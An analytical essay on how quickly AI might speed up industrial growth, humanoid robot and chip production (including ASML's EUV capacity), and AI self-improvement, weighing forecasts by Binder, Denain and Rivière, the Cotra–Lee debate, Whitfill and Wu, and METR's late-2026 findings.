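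In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops his assumption that robots would use the same production methods as people. Automated firms would not need offices, drivers' cabs or payroll departments. They could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since the economy would grow so fast that a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for most of the machine's life. They could also return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. Binder estimates that with these changes, industry could grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the savings from removing offices. The other savings involve a good deal of extrapolation, and nobody has run an industry that combines them.

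### Robots made by ordinary firms

Denain and Rivière ask more narrowly how many robots human-run firms could make by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They leave out robots building more robots. Besides the 16,000 humanoids and 16 million drones of 2025, they count about 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Output of arms, which do much of the robotic work in factories today, was doubling only about every eight years.

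The tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of reducers, the gearboxes in the robots' joints, which is enough for about 500,000 robots a year. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal ones. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. But existing supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders are only enough for 1.25 million humanoids, so the makers of those parts would have to expand too.

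Denain and Rivière think that producing 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Growth rates from past surges in demand had suggested 10–30 million, but they lowered their forecast after looking at factories and parts. Labour is a smaller obstacle than either. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, which 40,000 people could build and 40,000 to 120,000 could run.

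AI 2027 has a million robots made each month, or 12 million a year. That is slightly above Denain and Rivière's plausible range and two years sooner, though the scenario does not limit its figure to humanoids. Todd's figure of a billion is about a hundred times larger. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use four years after full automation, and Binder treats the rough match with Denain and Rivière's estimate as a sanity check. This check is weak because it compares robots in use with robots made each year, and because only Binder assumes full automation.

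Humanoid output has grown quickly since these forecasts, but published counts differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports two counts of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report that puts the figure at more than 40,000. Counts also differ for AgiBot, the largest maker. The company reported shipping 9,700 humanoids in that half-year (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026), while the market research firm IDC counted just over 8,600 (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026).

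The growth rates agree better. Counterpoint, another market research firm, found that shipments had risen by nearly 300% in a year, which means they doubled about every six months. IDC's figure of 432% means they doubled about every five months. Both are close to the six months that Denain and Rivière estimated for earlier years. Counterpoint then counted over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That is 64,000 a year, and three more six-month doublings would bring the rate to about 500,000, the present reducer limit, in early 2028. Reaching a million humanoids a month by the end of 2028 would require doubling about every four months from now on.

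Demand for humanoids may slow before a shortage of gearboxes limits production. DIGITIMES reports that much of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places. These sales help manufacturers gain experience, but they don't show that humanoids can yet build more humanoids.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimates of about a year all depend on machines doing essentially all the work. Binder argues that a few missing skills would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had been automated could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. If people had to do one task in five, labour would run short after a fivefold increase, or just over two doublings. The argument also assumes that people could learn the remaining tasks and get to where the work is, which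 Lee doubted in the debate with Cotra.

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder showed an industrial explosion is possible but said very little about how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder partly concedes it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only if full automation does not happen. Binder argues in the August essay that regulation and slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, because the countries that allowed it would soon be far richer than the rest.

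Binder's estimate holds technology fixed, which makes it cautious in one way, since AI would presumably invent better methods. But it also assumes that the advances needed for full automation have already been made.

A more serious weakness is that an input-output table reports averages for whole industries. Suppose an industry sells $100 billion of machine parts a year, including $1 billion of a precision gearbox that only a few firms can make. If output of the gearbox can double only every three years, growth in every product that needs it will eventually be limited to that rate, unless engineers find a way to use fewer gearboxes. The calculation would miss this limit because the table treats all the parts as one product, so ordinary gears can appear to make up for a lack of precision ones.

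Commenters on *AI Industrial Takeoff* raised this objection about advanced chips. Binder answered that chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, and that a builder can make up for long lead times by starting more factories. One commenter was not convinced that extra spending could expand such a complex industry fast enough, and thought chips might delay the fourth doubling even if they didn't delay the first. Binder agreed that a shortage might be hidden inside a larger industry and said he would look into it.

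The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* offers a partial answer by giving each industry its own delays, with extra time for chip factories to get into production. The growth rate barely changes, at 0.68 a year compared with 0.63 for a similar case in the simpler model. But the model doesn't account for whether enough lithography machines exist to fill those factories, and China's experience suggests that money does little to speed up the supply of those machines in the short run.

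Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything it uses, although its chip factories need lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. When he models the transition from today's economy, he keeps existing trade but assumes American industry supplies everything beyond that. To double its chip factories, the United States would then have to make lithography machines that no American company sells today.

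Binder's calculations for other rich countries give similar growth rates, averaging 0.54 a year with free labour, so the result does not seem to be specific to American industry. Binder could not find reliable data for China but expects somewhat faster growth there, because its industry uses more labour. Treating the economy as closed makes more sense for the whole world than for a single country, because the world contains every supplier it needs.

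## Which industrial delays greater intelligence could shorten

Most of the growth estimates above assume that machines can do all the work of production. Before they can, there may be a period when AI can do the thinking but has few robots to do the physical work. AI could then design a factory much faster, but the concrete would take about as long to set as it does now. How much industry sped up would depend on what was delaying it.

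The delays in the historical cases have seven main causes, though a single delay often has more than one.

| Cause | Example | What better thinking could change |
|---|---|---|
| Design errors | Ford had to redo 30,000 bomber drawings | Find many errors before anyone cuts metal |
| Poor coordination | Rubber plants outgrew the tyre factories | Balance the stages, given honest figures |
| Missing know-how | China worked on fighter engines for over 30 years | Reach a working process in fewer trials |
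| Scarce labour | Aircraft firms could not find enough managers | Supply managers and guide new workers |
| Physical waiting | A wafer takes about three months | Wait fewer times |
| Tool supply | Martin's Omaha plant had half its tools on time | Get more from each tool |
| Law and politics | Jesse Jones cancelled the first rubber plan | Speed up applications, but not decisions |

### Errors, coordination and know-how

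An AI that compared Consolidated's drawings with its templates could probably have found most of the errors that delayed Willow Run. But it could hardly have foreseen all the changes that crews would ask for after flying the plane in combat. More analysis would not have prevented every bad decision either. The Army, for instance, knew that the process at its Mesquite shell plant was unproven and accepted it anyway.

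Design software already catches many errors, yet Johnstone's small modern sample had about the same average learning loss as the wartime aircraft plants. A much more capable AI might reduce that loss, but this result is some reason not to assume it would.

The evidence that better coordination could shorten delays is more encouraging. The two companies that shared production lessons with Boeing lost far less than Ford did, though they also knew more about building aircraft. An AI planner might coordinate thousands of suppliers the way a joint committee coordinated these three companies. But it would need accurate information, which firms often have reasons to withhold. Wartime manufacturers hoarded aluminium, and chemical companies did not want to share their secrets with oil companies.

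Know-how seems to move quickly when the people who have it move too. TSMC's first Arizona fab, which had help from Taiwanese engineers, soon had yields at least as good as those in Taiwan. An AI with the same skills could work in every new factory at once, but somebody would first have to record those skills in a form it could learn from. The Shenzhen laboratory that built China's EUV prototype already films graduates taking apart lithography parts, and such recordings might help.

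### Labour, waiting, tools and politics

AI could relieve a shortage of managers and planners almost immediately, because each new copy needs only computing power. Manual labour is harder to supply without robots, but an AI could direct inexperienced people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra and Lee both think this is possible well before robots can do everything.

Planning cannot shorten the four years a guayule shrub needs to mature, or the 8,000 hours some cracks take to form in a jet engine. Engineers can sometimes speed up the damage in a test, but they need to know that the faster test causes the same kind of failure. An AI could help most by finding a way to avoid these waits or by making sure that nobody has to repeat them.

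Tools are scarce partly because factories use them badly. Boeing roughly tripled its Seattle factory's capacity by getting each B-17 through the building faster, so better organisation can reduce the need for some new equipment. But it can't substitute for a machine that a factory doesn't have. China, for example, still has no EUV machine that can make chips.

Political delays are the least likely to shrink. An AI could prepare a permit application in hours, but officials and courts would still decide when to rule on it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments about AI and economic growth, argues that regulation could keep growth from becoming ten times faster. But according to the review, such regulation would generally require lasting cooperation between countries, which might be infeasible when each has so much to gain from using AI.

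### How far faster thinking can speed up a project

Suppose that a share *p* of a project's critical path is thinking, such as design, planning and analysis, and that the rest is physical work and waiting. If the thinking becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of its original time. Therefore

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Amdahl's law says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If 60% of the critical path is thinking and AI does it ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it is about 2.2 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the other 40% would remain, so the project could be at most 2.5 times faster.

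| Share of thinking (*p*) | Speed-up, thinking 10 times faster | Speed-up, instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 |

The share of a project's time that faster thinking could save depends on which milestone one measures to. Tupolev's team took about ten months to get the Tu-4 drawings to the factory, and the first plane came out ten months later. If all of the first ten months had been thinking, doing it ten times faster would have cut the time to the first plane from 20 months to 11. But the Tu-4 took about four years to reach large-scale service, and the same saving would have cut that only from 48 months to 39. This calculation is crude, because people spent much of the first ten months measuring parts, and engineers later had to do a lot more thinking about the failing engines.

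The real gain can also be smaller than the formula gives, because once the thinking is faster, a different chain of steps may become the longest, such as one with an 18-month wait for a tool.

However, an able AI could also change the physical steps by removing some of them, running trials in parallel or choosing another process, so *p* and the time left over are not fixed. Suppose a chip factory needs six rounds of trials to reach a good yield, and each round takes three months to process the wafers and one month to analyse them, for a total of 24 months. Analysing ten times faster would cut this to 18.6 months. Even instant analysis would speed up the work by only a third, because analysis takes a quarter of the total time. But if the AI analysed ten times faster and also chose its trials so well that it needed only three rounds, the work would take 9.3 months, which is 2.6 times faster.

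Builders have saved time through their choice of process before. The Manhattan Project built its thermal diffusion plant as a copy of a working pilot plant, and the rubber programme made some of its butadiene from alcohol. Both choices saved more time than faster drafting could have.

Each of these methods has drawbacks. Parallel trials use up wafers that the factory could have sold. A new process can make workers' experience with the old one obsolete, and it may not work, as General Dynamics found at Mesquite. Knowing the better option also doesn't guarantee that anyone will choose it. The rubber planners knew that the alcohol process worked, yet they gave petroleum most of the capacity.

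### A chip engineer's case for a small effect

An engineer who develops AI for one of Samsung's US chip plants expects AI to do little for chip production in the short run. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the engineer imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do all computer-based office work ten times as fast as people. The trade association SEMI projects that capacity for advanced chips (7 nm and below) will grow by 14% a year. The engineer estimates that such an AI would raise this rate to only 16.8–18.2%, even with capable humanoid robots.

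The doubling time would then fall from 5.3 years to between 4.1 and 4.5. After three years, the world would be making only 8–11% more advanced chips than it would without the AI.

The table gives the engineer's reasons.

| Step | Time now | What AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Building a fab | 18–38 months | 3–6 months |
| Getting an EUV machine after ordering it | 12–18 months | little |
| Assembling the machine and setting it up | 7–9 months | little |
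| Raising yield on a leading-edge process | 1–2 years | time spent analysing results |
| Letting concrete reach full strength | about a month | nothing |

The engineer does expect AI to help a great deal with yield, which is the engineer's own job. But factories would still have to run real wafers, because nobody can simulate thousands of interacting steps accurately enough to predict whether a change at step 50 will cause a fault at step 350. Some faults appear only at high volume. Others do not show up in the sensor data, so an AI would have nothing to analyse until someone ran another trial.

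The engineer thinks robots would add little because advanced fabs already move and process wafers automatically. People mostly maintain and repair the machines, and a robot that mistook one seal for another could cause enormous losses. Fabs would want months of testing before they trusted a robot with this work. Technicians are in short supply, but a person can train for an entry-level job in 8–10 weeks, so the engineer thinks better training could fix the shortage faster than building millions of robots.

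These are good reasons to doubt a sudden jump in output. The figure itself has much weaker support. The engineer calls it "ultimately a guess", and it doesn't come from adding up the delays. If AI made every part of the expansion 1.2 to 1.3 times faster, the formula above would imply that thinking makes up only about 19–26% of the critical path. The engineer's estimate for building a fab implies anything from 9% to 37%, depending on which ends of the ranges one uses.

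The estimate also covers only the next two to three years, although the engineer set out to consider the next decade. A company that broke ground on a new fab today would barely have opened it in that time, so almost any new method of building fabs would look ineffective. The estimate also counts chips, so it leaves out better chip designs, which would give more computing power from the same number of wafers.

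Existing fabs could gain more from better yields. By the yield formula used earlier, cutting faults from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre would more than double the number of working large AI chips, without new tools. A mature process has fewer faults left to remove, so its gain would be smaller.

Another objection is that long delays need not mean slow growth, because builders can start more projects at once. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which AI systems replace workers, and find that a delay of a few years between investing in new AI workers and getting them reduces growth only slightly. They also complain that many people who predict bottlenecks never calculate how much growth the bottleneck would allow. But their model assumes that the price of computing hardware stays the same however much people buy, which would be false if chipmakers couldn't get enough lithography machines.

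### ASML's output as a limit

The engineer says in some places that ASML can make about 65 EUV machines a quarter, and in others about 65 a year. Only the yearly figure is plausible. ASML's *Financial performance* lists 48 EUV machines in the company's 2025 sales and 44 in 2024, while 65 a quarter would be 260 a year. The mistake may come from the total for all kinds of lithography machine, since ASML (2025) reported selling 67 new ones in the second quarter of 2025 and 66 in the third.

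In July 2026, ASML said it had capacity for about 65 standard ("low-NA") EUV machines that year (ASML, 2026). It also sells a newer "high-NA" type that prints finer patterns, but sold only four in 2025. The table shows past sales of the standard type and ASML's plans.

| Year | Standard EUV machines | Yearly multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 sold | – | – |
| 2025 | 44 sold | 1.05 | about 15 years |
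| 2026 | capacity of about 65 | 1.5 | about 21 months |
| 2027 | capacity of about 85, planned | 1.3 | about 32 months |
| 2028 | capacity of about 110, under study in July | 1.3 | about 32 months |

The jump in 2026 is between a sales figure and a capacity figure, so it probably overstates how fast ASML expanded. Even so, the company was aiming for about 60 machines a year in 2022 and was still well short of that in 2025. It raised its plans once chipmakers expected AI to keep demand high for years. Before then, a lack of orders may have limited production more than ASML's ability to build machines did.

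In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to expand beyond the extra 30% it had been considering for 2028. Some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

The engineer says it would count against the argument if AI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, because that would suggest that the real obstacles in manufacturing are organisational. ASML's plans as of July would get it to a little over half that rate by 2028.

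But output doesn't have to grow that fast to beat the engineer's estimate, because each year's production adds to the total in use, as it did with wartime machine tools. Suppose chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025. Adding 65, 85 and 110 in the next three years would increase the number in use by 22–24% a year, more than the 17–18% the engineer expects with the help of AI. Chip output might grow more slowly than this, since newer chips need more layers printed with EUV light and some machines will replace old ones, but the 14% baseline now looks low.

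ASML can expand for now without building new clean rooms by using its existing buildings better, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of ASML's July call with investors. ASML also sells upgrades that let machines already in chip factories process more wafers. AI could plausibly help with both. Suppliers are a harder problem. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 of them, and even if an AI planned ASML's own assembly perfectly, ASML would still have to wait for Zeiss to make the mirrors.

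These sources contain little measured evidence of how AI has affected manufacturing so far. ASML says it uses AI to improve the order of production steps, diagnose faults in customers' machines and shorten product development. It tracks efficiency as output per person, but does not report how much of any gain came from AI. Its sales grew faster than its research spending in 2025 (15.6% against 9.2%), but higher prices and a better mix of products could explain the difference. The Samsung engineer has spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip fabs, and gives no measured improvement in yield either. A more useful test would compare how long similar fabs take to get from their first tools to their planned yield, with and without heavy use of AI.

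### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated the timing of a much later milestone, self-sufficient AI. Cotra (2026) argued in *Self-sufficient AI* that it was plausible within five to ten years. Lee doubts it will happen even within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Part of the disagreement is about whether robots mainly lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra thinks brains are the bigger problem, as they were for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make many of the robots factories already produce much more useful. Lee would not be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but expects it to lack suitable bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right amount of force, and human bodies last for decades and repair themselves. Lee compares robots to aircraft,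 which outdo birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

Lee's scepticism also comes from reporting on robots that already worked. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where small robots made by Starship delivered lunch along the pavements, and they seemed ready to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon, and Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back. Ten years ago Waymo's self-driving cars could handle about 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. These two examples come from one field, but they are consistent with the long gap between the first unit and planned output in most of the industrial cases.

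Cotra and Lee also disagree about what AI would do for chip factories. Lee doubts that replacing people would make a fab run much faster, since machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra replies that the main gain would come from building more fabs, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand Cotra expects. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but wonders whether the real obstacle is transferring Taiwanese experts' tacit knowledge to another country.

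The Arizona fab suggests that this obstacle is smaller than Lee fears when the experts can help. It provides little evidence about Lee's harder case, in which the experts are gone and AI has only the machines and textbooks. China's EUV project is a little closer to that case, and it relied heavily on former ASML engineers. But Cotra expects companies to have trained AI on the experts' work by then, because doing so would be profitable.

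That incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that few people would bother to train an AI for each of the thousands of obscure parts and materials that chipmaking depends on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle them, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time. Lee expects companies to keep using cheaper specialised machines and to pay people for the last 1–5% of the work.

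Lee and Cotra would both watch the number of humanoid robots, how good their hands are, and what they cost. Lee would take a rapid rise in numbers, even of unimpressive robots, as a sign of having been too sceptical. The recent growth in humanoid shipments is some evidence for Cotra's view, but shipment counts don't show how often the robots break down, which Lee considers just as important. Cotra would also like someone to count the people the AI supply chain still needs and track how that number falls. Cotra guesses it is now in the tens of millions.

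## What industrial delays mean for AI self-improvement

An AI system could help make its successors more capable in three ways. It could improve the software that runs on existing chips, design better chips, or help build more chips and power stations. Each is a feedback loop, because the improved AI can do the same work faster. Industrial history is good evidence about the speed of the third loop and weaker evidence about the second. It is hardly evidence about the first, because a lab can change its software without waiting for a factory.

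### Three loops with different delays

| Loop | Typical delay | Recent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | weeks to months | efficiency grows 3- to 10-fold a year |
| Better chip designs | about one to three years | computation per dollar doubles about every two years |
| More chips and power | several years | the stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year |

Forethought estimates that one round of the software loop takes months and one round of the factory loop takes years. Small software updates can be quicker. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model in five weeks in autumn 2026, though the four probably shared much of their development. The growth rates for software and the stock of chips are estimates that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues collected in *The Economics of Recursive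 Self-Improvement* (2026). Software efficiency here means how little computing it takes to reach a given level of ability.

Nobody knows for certain how well a new chip works until a factory has made some, which takes months. If the first chips have faults, the designers fix the design and wait again. A reasonable guess for the whole process, including the initial design work and the ramp-up in production, is one to three years.

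An example from the third loop is TSMC's first Arizona fab, which took four and a half years from announcement to volume production. Data centres are quicker to build, but Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

The loop with the longest delay still grows quickly, at 3.3-fold a year, which means doubling every seven months. Better designs account for part of this growth. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about 1.4-fold a year, so buying more chips accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.3. Chipmakers have probably supplied those chips partly by giving AI a larger share of their existing factories, much as wartime America moved aluminium and workers into aircraft production.

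### Whether thinking can replace experiments

If AI is to improve quickly before new factories open, the software loop has to produce large gains on roughly the present stock of chips. The main doubt is that AI research may need too much computing power for that, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models.

Suppose a lab gained a million AI researchers overnight but no extra computing power for experiments. The new researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models and stop the unpromising ones early. If this worked well, their labour would make up for much of the missing computing power. But if every good idea still needed a large experiment, most of the researchers would spend their time waiting for computing power.

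Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, a firm that keeps its costs down uses about σ% more computing per worker. If σ is above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and progress on fixed hardware has a maximum speed however many researchers join. In the usual formula, with equal weight on labour and computing, that limit is

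maximum speed = 2^(σ / (1 − σ)) times the starting speed

| σ | Maximum speed on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The debate therefore depends on fairly small differences in σ. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that a similar value in AI research would soon stop a software-only explosion.

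### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so they could measure how much more computing the developers used per employee as its relative price fell.

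Their first calculation gives σ = 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes. Their second allows for the growing size of AI models by assuming that an experiment is informative only when it is close in scale to the largest models. Research then depends on how many such experiments a lab can afford, and the price of these experiments has risen faster than wages. This calculation gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

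The difference matters because of how Whitfill and Wu model progress. If *A* is the quality of the software, then

rate of improvement in *A* = θ × *A*^φ × (research effort)^λ

where θ is a constant, φ measures how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, a better *A* also means more research labour. If σ is above 1, software improvement can then become explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If σ is below 1, it needs φ alone to be greater than 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

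Neither estimate is reliable. The first fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but one is above 1 and the other is below it. This difference might not matter in practice for a long time, since the formula above would put the maximum speed at about 300 times today's.

The second estimate has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing and assumed it was always a third of training computing. The number of large experiments a lab can run therefore never changes in their data, and all the variation in experiments per employee comes from staff numbers. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. The assumption could bias the results if the true ratio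 changed over time, but not if it was wrong by the same factor every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive.

### Reasons to think computing is a weak limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, replied to Epoch AI's argument. It points out that studies of manufacturing usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, while automated research could increase labour many thousandfold. Those studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to find a higher σ, perhaps because firms have time to develop methods that make better use of plentiful labour, and automated researchers might reorganise their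 work in days or weeks.

Forethought also argues that more efficient software lets labs run more experiments. If a lab needs half as much computing to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size. Software progress did not slow down, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments near the size of the largest models count.

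This is a good but not decisive reply to Whitfill and Wu's second calculation. Leading labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year in the mid-2020s, and the extra people may have made up for the lack of large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that training methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some software gains may therefore be available only to labs that keep increasing their computing power.

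Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that better software could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Effective compute would have to double about 17 times, or once every three weeks.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less optimistic about the returns to research. They take σ to be 1 and give computing about two-thirds of the weight, so ten times as much labour increases research effort only about 2.2-fold (the cube root of ten). This cuts the returns to research labour to about a third, below the level an explosion would need.

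Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, which avoids the need to estimate σ. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, after models had gained about 16 points. That is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

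However, the 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency triples each year. At the highest estimate they list, a tenfold gain, the threshold would be about 7%, which the present 9% already exceeds. But research spending has probably grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. They expect the gain per point to keep rising in any case.

Even with enough chips, AI research might have to wait for tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies this possibility using a model that leaves out computing shortages.

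### What the labs reported in late 2026

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

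Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress counts as dramatic acceleration if AI, rather than extra computing, is the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. But METR's finding is about whether computing grew faster than before, so it doesn't show how fast progress would be if computing stopped growing.

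By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The model covered in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) scored above the lab's usual trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

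On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in improving itself had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Faisal says this help includes designing and debugging new models and producing training data for them. A lab could rely on it heavily and still progress at its old rate if the remaining problems were getting harder. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after later Gemini 4 models had been released.

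*TasteVal*, a benchmark published in October (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), comes closer to measuring whether thinking can replace computing. It tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems and compared them with 24 human experts, at least two per problem. Each model or person designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments on a single Nvidia chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so in this setting better choices helped as much as a chip more than twice as fast.

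Models' efficiency at matching experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

In the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, the models mostly tuned or combined known methods. No submission contained a newly invented component. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant.

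An AI that could predict the result of an experiment would not need to run it. On the benchmark's problems, models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction, and if the present trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030. These experiments were all small, so the results don't show whether labs can do without large ones, which is the question behind Whitfill and Wu's second calculation.

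### When AI might take over AI research

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier, mainly because of METR's report. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

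They estimate that AI is already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. That is a good reason to update, but also to be cautious about the model. Much of the new evidence also comes from one company.

Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-author, expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

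If Lifland and colleagues are right, the first AI systems to take over AI research will run almost entirely on chips from fabs that companies have already built or started. Erdil's median date would instead leave companies time to plan, build and ramp up three fabs one after another, each taking as long as TSMC's first in Arizona.

### What new chips add over two years

Suppose a lab's stock of chips doubles every year, while its software efficiency doubles every six months in one case and every three months in another. The lab's *effective computing power* is its stock of chips multiplied by its software efficiency.

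| Over two years | Software doubles every 6 months | Software doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from software | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| Gain from chips | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Combined gain | 64-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Time to the same gain without new chips | 3 years | 2½ years |

The new chips save a year in the slower case and six months in the faster one. A fixed rate of chip growth saves less time when software improves faster.

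Recent growth has depended more on hardware than this example suggests. If the stock of computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, it would grow 11-fold in two years. Over the same period, software would contribute a factor of 100 at the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, and a factor of 9, slightly less than hardware, at the lowest.

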